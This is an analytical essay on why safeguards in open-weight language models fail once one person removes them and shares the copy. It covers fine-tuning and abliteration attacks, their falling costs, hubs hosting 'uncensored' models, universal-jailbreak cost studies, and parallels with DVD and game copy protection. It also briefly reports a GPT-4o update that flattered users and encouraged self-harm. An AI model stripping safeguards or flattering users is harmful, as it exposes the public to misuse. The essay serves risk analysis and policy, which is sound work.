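# How one modified copy of an open-weight AI model serves every later user

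## Open weights, safeguards and how they are removed

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns an input into an output through a very long series of calculations. The numbers that determine those calculations are the model's weights, or parameters. A small model has a few billion of them. Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour, for instance by training it to follow instructions. The finished weights encode nearly all of the model's abilities. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are a file, and copying them costs no more than copying any other file of the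 same size.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers do not release the training code or data.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

Most people use AI through a company's service. The company's computers run the model and send back only the answer, so the weights never leave the company. After release, the company can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a proposal from an advocacy foundation that wants to restrict access to the most capable systems. When someone downloads the weights, they can run the model on a computer they choose, and the developer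 loses all of these powers over that copy.

Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and puts gpt-oss-120b's downloads from a single website at over 3 million a month.

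The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. Researchers without a large budget can study the inner workings of a model close to the best available, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and developers can adapt a model to a language that the big companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

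Companies that host models usually add filters, separate programs that check each request and answer and block the ones they classify as harmful. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and an honest business that builds a product on the model may well want them. But Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. The filter and the model are separate programs, and the computer's owner decides which to run. A person running the model at home can also delete the system prompt, a standing instruction that a service places before every conversation and that sometimes contains safety rules.

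### Trained refusal and missing knowledge

Anything meant to stop a determined downloader therefore has to be in the weights, so a "safeguard" for an open-weight model means something built into the weights to prevent harmful use. Developers have two quite different ways to do this.

The usual safeguard in an open-weight model is trained refusal. During post-training, the developer shows the model many examples of harmful requests being politely refused, until it refuses such requests by itself. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer comes from pre-training, and refusal training leaves most of it in place. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues describes fine-tuning, the method behind much of this training, as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay intact.

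Researchers have put this into a small formula. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a model's effective dangerous capability as the product of two rates:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is how often the model gets dangerous questions right, and compliance is how often it answers them. A model that would answer 80% of such questions correctly but complies with only 5% of them has a score of 0.04, the product of the two. If someone raises compliance to 95%, the score becomes 0.76, though the model has learned nothing new. FAR.AI found this pattern with dangerous chemistry questions, which the original Llama models tended to refuse and the versions without refusal mostly answered. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the paper on the same work, covers models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and reports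 that the gap between the safeguarded and the stripped model widens with size, so refusal training conceals more in larger models.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge answers dangerous questions less accurately, and one way to keep it from learning that knowledge is to filter the pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text related to biological threats. A keyword list picked out documents with two or more suspicious terms, and a small classifier then judged which of those to discard. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keywords caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did far worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology and showed no measurable loss elsewhere.

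The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as favourable to filtering for whole technical fields but unfavourable for simple tendencies such as toxicity, where there is no body of expert knowledge to leave out. They consider it an open question whether filtering suits hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

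Like filtering, unlearning aims to leave a model without knowledge of a particular subject, but it does so through further training meant to suppress what the model has already learned. So far its results have looked more like those of refusal training, since outside testers have usually restored the suppressed knowledge with a modest amount of retraining.

An attacker can remove trained refusal by switching off a behaviour, but a model that lacks the knowledge has to be taught the subject. That takes suitable material and, in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, more than ten times as much training as it took to undo safeguards added after pre-training.

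### What fine-tuning and abliteration change

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal workings that makes a safeguard stop working. Fine-tuning, the older method, is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Each example changes many weights slightly, until the model's answers resemble the examples. Most fine-tuning is ordinary product work, such as adapting a model to legal drafting. The same process will remove refusal if the examples show helpful answers to harmful requests. Toh and Jain, summarizing earlier experiments, estimate that this takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

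People sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training on ordinary, harmless data sets also weakened refusal, though less than deliberate attacks did. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, so an attacker would use it to restore knowledge the model is missing.

Researchers have also removed refusal behavior from closed models, using the fine-tuning services that some companies offer customers. Toh and Jain point out that the company can detect such an attack and revoke access to the resulting model, but nobody can do either with a model whose weights have been downloaded.

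Abliteration involves no training. As a model processes text, it holds intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. A pattern in these numbers, which researchers call a direction, can correspond to a particular concept or behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that governed refusal. When they erased it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. They then made the erasure permanent by editing the weights directly so that no part of the model could produce the pattern. One edited model, Qwen 7B, complied with 79% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests,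 up from 7% before the edit.

Results for Llama-2 7B were less uniform. The edited model complied with 23% of the requests when it had its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety rules, and with 80% when it did not. The higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model because the attacker can leave the prompt out.

Later work showed that the 2024 account of refusal as a single switch was too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request was unclear, and found a distinct direction for each. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place. This offers developers little reassurance, because an attacker only needs an edit that works well enough, even if the theory behind it is incomplete.

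The edit is also less precise than its reputation suggests. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) calls abliteration the standard recipe behind popular "uncensored" models and tests what else it changes. He gave original and abliterated versions of two models a decision task that never triggered refusal, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect. He found several, including a change in confidence, which fell in one model and rose in the other. The study is a draft by an independent researcher, and all the edited models came from one maker, so some of the effects may come from how that maker edits models. Even so, the results are evidence against treating a modified model as the original without its refusals.

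Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make the job laborious. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, takes nearly the same view but qualifies it with "probably". The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* quotes the team behind TamperBench, a tool for simulating many kinds of attack, as saying that today's defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. If that is right, the useful way to compare safeguards is by their durability, meaning the least effort an attacker needs to remove one by any method that works.

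### Hubs, quantization and home computers

People who tamper with a model sometimes publish the result on a model hub, a website where anyone can publish and download models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. Hubs host millions of models, and Toh and Jain point out that a substantial share are variants of a small number of original releases. Most variants are harmless, but Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands are modified models, meaning copies whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Their makers usually label them "uncensored" or "abliterated", so they are easy to find by searching.

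10a Labs' survey *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) distinguishes producers, who remove the safeguards and publish the result, from repackagers, who convert already modified models into formats that run on ordinary hardware without altering the safeguards themselves. The conversion usually involves quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too large for most home graphics cards, but only about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on many laptops. Quantization reduces quality somewhat, but usually little enough that users accept it.

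Free programs download and run the models. One of them, Ollama, has its own library of models and can do both with a single command. The user then has a chatbot that works without an account or an internet connection and leaves no record with any company. Setting it up doesn't require the skill needed to tamper with the model.

### The claim and the questions it raises

These facts support an argument that appears in some form in much of the writing on open-weight models. Someone tampers with a model once, and the result is a file that anyone can copy without loss and the original developer cannot recall. If all of this holds, the difficulty of removing a safeguard protects the public only until one capable person removes it and publishes the modified model. After that, anyone who wants the model only has to download it.

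An attacker has to remove a model's safeguards only once, but has to tamper with each new release separately. This is true whether the attacker switched off refusal or taught the model a subject it was missing, because both changes are in the weights and are copied with them. Copies are exact, as with any digital file, so they also carry the side effects of the tampering, though quantized versions are approximations. Bengio and colleagues note that a hub can delete a model from its own site, and that this is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Motivated users can still find copies that others have stored or published elsewhere, and 10a Labs found modified models spread over separate accounts, formats and websites that no single company controls.

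A developer who tests safeguards has to assume some attacker budget, the most an attacker is able and willing to spend on tampering. Suppose the developer fears a lone would-be poisoner with a laptop. If that person can download a model someone else has modified, the relevant budget may be that of the sharer, the attacker who publishes, sells or leaks the modified model. The sharer may have far more money and skill than the poisoner, and no harmful plan.

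A developer or regulator who wants a model released only if its safeguards are hard enough to remove has to decide how hard is enough. It is unclear where to set this durability threshold when one person can remove the safeguards and share the modified copy with everyone.

If most users get modified models from a few websites, or hubs, removing the models from those hubs might restore some of the protection that tampering destroyed. How much it restores depends on who is looking for a copy and how many other places have one.

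## How sharing turns a cost per user into a single cost

In weighing the risks of open weights, Bengio and colleagues write that "many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards". They add that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. If a safeguard stops everyone except experts who have time to spare, a developer has far fewer people to worry about.

The claim about skill is true, but it is about how many people can tamper with a model. Misuse depends more on how many people can get a model that someone else has already tampered with, and downloading a file takes hardly any skill and less incentive. Someone idly curious about what a chatbot would say about poisons will not spend a weekend and a few hundred dollars to find out, but might spend ten minutes on a download.

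An early leak, of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, shows how one person can make restricted weights available to everyone. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who requested them, but within a couple of weeks someone had put them on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, describes the leak in Filan's interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. He considers it predictable, since Meta had given access to thousands of people. That LLaMA was a raw model with no refusal training, so nobody had to modify it to remove refusals.

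### Counting users with and without sharing

In a group of N people who each want a modified copy of the same model, each person has a budget for tampering, and the model's safeguards have a durability D. The two are easiest to compare in dollars, with time and skill converted into money. Downloading and running the modified model costs a further c, which everyone in the group can afford.

Suppose first that nobody shares. Everyone who wants the modified model has to do the tampering themselves, and a person succeeds only if their budget is at least D:

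users without sharing = number of people with a budget of at least D

Each of these users pays D + c, so as D rises, the people with the smallest budgets drop out first. Budgets vary widely in a large population, so the number of users falls gradually, and almost any increase in durability keeps somebody out.

Now suppose that some people publish what they make. One of them pays D, and everyone else pays only c. It no longer matters that most of the group could not have afforded the tampering. The budget that counts is the highest sharer budget, B*, the largest that any sharer has:

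users with sharing = N, if D is no higher than B*

users with sharing = number of people with a budget of at least D who keep their copy private, if D is higher than B*

The number of users stays at N however much D rises, until D passes B*. Then it drops almost to nothing, because the only people left are those rich enough to do the tampering and unwilling to pass on the result. Below that point, the average cost is

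cost per user = D/N + c

The sharer usually pays all of D, so D/N is an average, not the amount each user pays. It is also the price at which someone selling copies would break even.

In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 would-be users can spend up to $100 on tampering, 900 up to $10,000, 99 up to $100,000, and one up to $5 million. If everyone is willing to share, B* is $5 million.

| Durability (D) | Users without sharing | Users if everyone shares | Tampering cost per user if everyone shares |
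|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | half a cent |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 cents |
| $50,000 | 100 | 10,000 | $5 |
| $1 million | 1 | 10,000 | $100 |
| $6 million | 0 | 0 | none |

Raising durability from $50 to $50,000 makes the attack a thousand times more expensive. Without sharing, that stops 9,900 of the 10,000 people. With sharing, it stops none of them, even if durability rises further to $1 million. They all lose access at once when durability passes $5 million. If the richest person would keep their copy private, B* falls to $100,000, and at a durability of $1 million only that person has the model. People's budgets are the same in both cases, so to predict how many people a safeguard will stop, a developer needs to know which attackers would share as well as how much they can spend.

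Sharing affects how to interpret tests of new safeguards, which usually give the attacker a fixed allowance. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), for example, mentions 500 steps of fine-tuning as a reasonable limit, where a step is one small update of the weights. If every user had to remove the safeguard themselves, one that survived the 500-step attacks the researchers tried would help in proportion to the number of attackers who stop at 500 steps, but when modified copies are shared, it helps only if everyone who would share one stops there.

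### What removal has cost since 2023

So far, the durability of real models has been near the top of the table, where the figures are lowest. Ladish tells Filan that before 2023 many people would have guessed that an attacker with the weights could cheaply reverse refusal training, but he thinks nobody had tested it. His team had started on a small model from Stanford, then switched to Llama 2 when Meta released it after a large effort on safety training.

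*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reported undoing the refusal training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities intact. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported doing the same to the 70-billion-parameter version, also for less than $200, on a single graphics processor. The modified model refused about 1% of requests on two standard tests. Ladish did not claim that the results were very dangerous. He told Filan that the modified Llama 2 would answer any question but was "just not that smart".

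The price then fell quickly. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusal training from Meta's next generation of models for less than 50 cents for the 8-billion-parameter model and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger job took 45 minutes on one processor. He estimated that the computing time for such work had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and then to minutes, and he expected the cost to fall another two- to tenfold in 2025. He measured how often the models tried to comply, which is weak evidence of the quality of their answers, though their scores on exam-style tests hardly dropped.

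Volkov also pointed out that an attacker can share the changes without redistributing the model. The changes fit into an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per weight, takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the add-on. Someone who already has the official version needs to download only the small file.

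In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times, journalists used a free program to remove the refusals of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security, told WXXI News that the job once needed a senior data scientist and that a $400 laptop was now enough. The WXXI article, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

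The calculation suggests that ordinary people had access to modified models before tampering became easy enough for them to do it themselves. A great many people could already afford the $200 cost, and if even a few of them shared their modified models, everyone else could download them. The fall from $200 to almost nothing probably changed the number of users less than the headlines imply.

The fall in cost did change how many models people modify and how soon. Volkov noted that in 2024 a good modified version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 20 days to appear. The free program's developer told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the safeguards of Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are different models, and a first attempt may be worse than a polished one, so the comparison is loose. The lower cost also lets hobbyists modify models that no one would have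 spent $200 on.

The same man claimed that people had used his program to make more than 3,500 modified models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. That is about 3,700 downloads per model, so even at the 2023 price of $200, the tampering would have cost about 5 cents per download. This estimate is rough, since nobody has checked his figures, one person can download a model many times, and a few popular models probably account for most of the total. But it would have to be many times too low for the tampering cost to matter to a typical user.

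Published prices usually cover computing but not labour. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarizes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert reduced the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour would cost $1,000. The model's durability, counting both computing and labour, would then be about $1,500, which one well-paid hobbyist could afford.

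Hadley (2026), in the CTC Sentinel article *Guardrails Under Test*, says that safeguards can "probably" be removed from every open-weight model, though removal is harder for larger models and can damage a model's performance. He says that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and he cites experiments that removed refusals from a model with a trillion parameters. He also says that the modified versions circulate as freely as the originals and on the same websites.

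### Why a shared jailbreak is easier to stop

Users of a hosted model cannot edit its weights, but they can try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. Some jailbreaks work on only one question, while others are reusable, meaning the same text gets the model to answer many different harmful requests. As with a modified model, one person can find a reusable jailbreak and everyone else can copy it, and a page of text is even easier to share than a model.

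In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They randomly combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks and tried them on four leading hosted models. They counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, four covering weapons and explosives and one covering hacking. In July 2026, finding one with their tools cost an average of about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that this did not prove those two models secure.

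Random search was also inefficient against the weaker models, producing 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. When experienced people chose the combinations, 500 candidates produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro thus cost between tens and hundreds of dollars, close to the "less than $200" it took to remove Llama 2's safeguards in 2023. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Timm and colleagues already had a toolkit and the Llama attack produced a permanently altered model. But they are close enough to show that keeping a model's weights private does not by itself make it expensive to break.

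When a jailbreak for a hosted model becomes popular, the company can see it too and can patch it. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, partly because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of well-known ones. A jailbreak that spreads widely is therefore likely to stop working sooner, whereas each extra copy of a modified model makes that model harder to remove from circulation.

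Patching turns the one-time cost into a recurring one, but the recurring cost can still be small. Suppose a company patches every public jailbreak after exactly a week, and a new one always costs $278 to find. A year's supply costs about $14,500, which is less than $1.50 each for 10,000 users. Blocking only particular wordings therefore doesn't make a model much more expensive to misuse. Blocking the underlying technique works better, because the next jailbreak then costs more to find than the last. The company can also close the accounts of people it catches. After each patch, every user has to find out what works now, whereas someone with a modified model on their own disk can keep using it.

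All of this depends on the company making the effort. FAR.AI also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and found that a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor still worked unchanged. *Security Stress Test* describes this as a sign that DeepSeek's updates, if there were any, had not addressed a publicly known weakness. DeepSeek could still block that prompt on any service it runs itself, but not on copies that people have downloaded. For those copies, the posted prompt does much the same job as a modified model, and nobody has to edit any weights.

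When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the change reached everyone who used the model, including anyone who preferred the flattering version. If someone found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but as Bengio and colleagues note, the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. An honest business probably would adopt it, but a person who wants the fault has no reason to.

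To prepare for misuse, OpenAI also tested how dangerous a modified copy of gpt-oss could be. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its high capability thresholds. This kind of test remains useful even if removing the safeguards costs almost nothing, unlike a test of how often the unmodified model refuses.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

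The calculation assumes that someone who can afford to modify the model will do it and share the result. In the invented example, 100 people could pay $50,000 to modify the model, but each of them would be better off if one of the other 99 did it. If they all wait, nobody gets a modified model. This matters little at 2026 prices, when a person who spends a few dollars for their own benefit loses nothing by uploading the file. It could matter a lot for a model that cost $1 million to modify.

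Sharing can also raise the amount someone will spend. A person who would pay $100 for a modified model of their own might invest far more if they expected to sell copies. If all 10,000 people in the example paid $10 each, a seller would take in $100,000, twice a durability of $50,000. B* may therefore be higher than the most any sharer would spend for private use.

The number of would-be users, N, is also not fixed, because some people become interested only when a modified model is free and easy to find. N includes everyone who wants a modified model, whether or not they intend harm. Many of those 13 million downloads may have come from people who were tired of a chatbot refusing to write violent fiction. The calculation measures how many people have access to a modified model, and estimating harm also requires knowing who they are and what the model adds to what they could already do.

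The cost c also varies a lot. It is close to zero for a model that fits on a laptop, but Hadley puts a model with 2.8 trillion parameters beyond the reach of an individual with home hardware. He calls this a matter of logistics, not safety, because someone with enough equipment could modify such a model and sell access to it over the internet. The customers would then share the cost of both the hardware and the tampering.

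The calculation leaves out time. It measures a safeguard's durability only as the money needed to break it, so it treats one broken on the day of release the same as one that holds for six months, although those six months may be worth having.

Making safeguards more durable is useful only up to a point. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* assumes that an attacker will not use a large fraction of the computing that it took to pre-train the model, since at that point the attacker could train a model without safeguards instead. For a leading model that limit is very high, but an attacker can usually download a modified version of some other model. If a slightly weaker model is already available without safeguards, a new and more durable one denies the attacker only the difference in capability between the two. A developer deciding how much to spend on durability therefore has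 to know which modified models are already in circulation, including those based on competitors' models.

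## What copy protection shows about a single break

Publishers of films, music and games faced the same costs long before language models existed. A film can cost millions to make and almost nothing to copy, and a studio that sells it on a disc has to give the buyer's machine the means to play it. Publishers responded with copy protection, also called digital rights management or DRM, which lets customers play a film or run a program but tries to stop them from making a usable copy. The buyer owns the disc and the player and can work on them for as long as they like, much as someone who has downloaded a model's weights can work on the weights.

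### A broken copy and a broken method

Engineers call this problem "break once, run everywhere". After one person strips the protection from a film, the unprotected file plays on any machine. A modified copy of an open-weight model closely fits this description.

Security researchers also speak of a class break, which *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) describes as a vulnerability that breaks a whole class of systems at once, such as every computer that runs a particular operating system. One clever person works out the attack and writes software that automates it. The free program that journalists used on Llama 3.3 comes close to this, since it works on models from several companies and its users don't need to understand the method.

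A better safeguard might defeat that program and end the class break for new models, but the modified copies already in circulation would still work.

### The darknet argument

In the early 2000s, when most home users still connected by telephone modem, four Microsoft employees (Biddle, England and two colleagues) wrote *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, the best-known account of why copy protection fails. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied CDs and passwords sent by email.

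The argument assumes that some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link users to one another. If the first assumption holds, every protection system leaks popular works, because somebody, possibly an expert, will get past it. If the other two also hold, the leaked copy reaches people who could never have broken the protection themselves.

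The conclusion depends heavily on the third assumption. Biddle and colleagues say even sophisticated protection would be "inherently ineffective" if a network could deliver any file instantly to everyone who wanted it. But even weak protection would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Suppose 10,000 people want a film and one in 1,000 can break its protection. On a single network, all 10,000 get the film. If they are split into 100 groups of 100 that never exchange files, the ten people who can break the protection can supply at most ten groups, or 1,000 people.

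Real networks fall between these extremes. Biddle and colleagues thought lawsuits might close the big public file-sharing services and push people back towards sharing among friends. They did not think this would protect popular works for long, since social circles overlap and a few enthusiasts move files between them. Obscure works would be harder to find. If modified models spread in the same way, a person without access to a hub could probably still get a well-known one from an acquaintance, but might never find one that few people had downloaded.

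File sharing also offers some evidence on whether people will share when they could wait for someone else to do it. Most people on Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, downloaded without offering anything in return, and a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files, but the network still worked. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook on security, describes hobbyists who removed the protection from PC software for sport and raced to publish the result after each launch. This suggests that someone will volunteer to make a break if it is cheap. It is much weaker evidence about a break that costs $1 million, because nobody spends that much for sport.

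Biddle and colleagues also warned publishers that stronger protection could reduce sales. Paying customers got the worse product, because protected songs came with restrictions and pirated copies played anywhere. Developers of open-weight models face a similar risk. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, people with no bad intentions have a reason to look for a modified copy, and the audience for modified models grows.

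### DVD encryption, broken for good

When the electronics industry introduced the DVD in 1996, Hollywood refused to release its best films without copy protection, so the industry rushed to add the Content Scramble System (CSS). According to Anderson, its keys were 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, but poor design effectively reduced this to 16 bits, or 65,536. A Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, reverse-engineered CSS and wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. The film industry won injunctions against people who posted DeCSS, and opponents reprinted it on T-shirts and set it to music. Norway prosecuted Johansen, who won his case on appeal in 2003.

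Some people wanted DeCSS for reasons other than piracy. The industry's rules for player software were incompatible with Linux, the open-source operating system, so Linux users had to break CSS to watch DVDs on their own computers.

The industry had no way to repair CSS. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributes this to CSS having only a few distinct player identities, each shared by a large number of players. If new discs had refused a compromised identity, every player sharing it would have been unable to play them, including those owned by honest customers. The break therefore applied to future discs as well as existing ones.

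DVDs still sold extremely well, and by 2008 they brought in most of Disney's money. Anderson had predicted this in 2001, partly because copying was still a nuisance. Sending a 4-gigabyte film to a friend took hours on a home connection, and disk space was scarce. The protection had failed completely, but pirated copies were inconvenient enough that many customers kept buying DVDs.

### AACS, which could renew itself

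The industry designed its next system, AACS, for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, assuming that people would break it. AACS allowed for about two billion player identities, so the licensing authority could shut out one player or a few without affecting the rest.

A "title key" encrypts the film, and each disc carries several locked copies of that key. A player uses its own secret keys to unlock one of them. To blacklist a player, the authority has new discs made with no copy of the title key that the player's keys can unlock. Discs already in the shops do not change, so keys stolen from that player will always work on them.

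Attackers first published title keys, each of which unlocked only one film. In February 2007 a hacker calling himself Arnezami extracted a more general key from a software player. It apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale, because of a quirk in how the industry had set up its first discs. Princeton CITP predicted at the time that the key would become less useful as new discs appeared. Attempts to suppress it went badly, and EDUCAUSE Review reported over 1.5 million search results for the start of the key.

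The authority blacklisted the leaked keys, but player manufacturers had a right to 90 days' notice, and the first updated discs were due about three months after the leak. Customers who got them early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. Then, days before the official release, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program to handle the new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted the others. The authority could blacklist that key too, but only after another 90 days.

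Blacklisting could also backfire. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Game Theory of Blacklisting* describes an attacker who keeps a player's keys secret and releases title keys for a few films a week. Once the authority blacklists the player's keys, he has no reason to keep them secret, and if he publishes them, anyone can decrypt every disc made before the blacklisting. The authority may therefore do better to tolerate the slow release of title keys.

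How much protection survives this contest depends on two lengths of time. In Princeton CITP's *AACS: Modeling the Battle*, C is the average time an attacker needs to compromise a new player, and L measures how quickly a disc loses its commercial value. The value of protecting a disc falls exponentially after release, in proportion to e^(−t/L), where t is the time since release. If both sides play well, the studios keep approximately this share of what perfect protection would have earned them:

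share kept = C / (C + L)

A simpler case, with one film and one permanent break, gives the same expression. If the break happens at time t, the studio has already collected a share 1 − e^(−t/L) of the value. Averaging this over random break times with a mean of C gives exactly C / (C + L). If a break takes three weeks on average and L is twelve weeks, the studio keeps 3/15, or 20%, of the value. The Princeton post's guess was weeks for C and months for L, which was bad news for AACS, but it had no good data on either.

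Renewal worked better for pay-TV companies. Their subscribers' smartcards gave the set-top box a new key about every half-second, and pirates sold cloned cards. By the middle of 1995, according to Anderson, Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to them. Operators replaced the cards from time to time and broadcast small pieces of code that genuine cards ran correctly but cloned cards did not. A pirate who had broken the system could therefore lose his customers a month later. Prosecutions and better cards eventually put the main pirates out of business.

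### What delay was worth to game publishers

A study of PC games comes closer than the film and television evidence to measuring what a delay is worth when the eventual break is permanent. Publishers have used the Denuvo protection system since 2014, and crackers defeat it within days in some games and much later in others. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

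Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of user reviews and players on Steam. He then compared cracked games with similar games that nobody had cracked yet. Comparing a game's sales before and after a crack would not have been enough, because sales of nearly every game fall quickly after launch. In a passage that TweakTown quotes, he says he relied on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the timing of a crack is more or less a matter of luck, sales of the uncracked games show what the cracked ones would otherwise have earned.

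Games cracked very early lost about 20% of their total revenue on average. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* puts the loss at 5% for games cracked after six weeks. According to heise's *Games*, a crack more than twelve weeks after release made practically no difference because the games were earning so little by then. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo at that point with minimal losses and might even gain some customers who dislike it.

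For a game that would have earned $10 million, these figures imply a loss of $2 million if crackers succeed in the first week, $500,000 if they need six weeks, and almost nothing if they need twelve. So a protection system that is certain to fail can still be worth up to $2 million if it lasts three months. The loss falls to a quarter in about five weeks, so it halves roughly every two and a half weeks. At that rate it would be about 1% of revenue after twelve weeks, in line with what Volckmann found, although this is a rough estimate because the curve is drawn through only two averages.

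The estimate could be wrong in several ways. Reviews and player counts are imperfect stand-ins for sales. If crackers concentrate on the most popular games, the timing of cracks is not random. And since all 86 games used Denuvo, comparing them cannot show how many customers Denuvo drove away. But the main result, that publishers lose less revenue when a break comes later, is what one would expect for a product that sells mostly in its first weeks.

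### What carries over to open-weight models

The darknet argument applies to open-weight models with little change. Biddle and colleagues limited it to works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, which includes models with published weights, and excluded military and industrial secrets. Their assumption about fast connections is far safer now than it was when people used modems. Their conclusion also matches the abrupt change in the number of users once durability exceeds the highest sharer budget.

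The developer of an open-weight model cannot renew the protection on a model it has already released, just as AACS could not protect discs already in the shops. It can put a stronger safeguard into its next model, as a studio could put new keys on its next film, but this protects less because last year's modified model may be good enough for someone who wants help with a crime, while last year's film won't satisfy someone who wants to see this week's. The closest counterpart to the pay-TV operators is a company that hosts its model. Software vendors have also moved towards hosting, and Anderson writes that their copying problem largely disappeared once they ran part of each program on their own servers.

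Delay helps with models too, because a modified model adds less danger as better ones become available. Suppose, for illustration, that this extra danger fades with an L of one year. The 20-day delay before a good modified version of the larger Llama 3 appeared would then have prevented about 5% of the harm the model could add. The 90-minute delay claimed for Gemma 4 would have prevented less than 0.02%.

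Even this may be too generous, because it assumes that misuse, like game sales, is heaviest at release. Misuse could easily grow later, as people hear about a modified model and the hardware to run it gets cheaper. A few weeks' delay would then cover the period when the model was least likely to do harm. But a short delay could be worth more than the formula implies if people use the time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could help attackers find.

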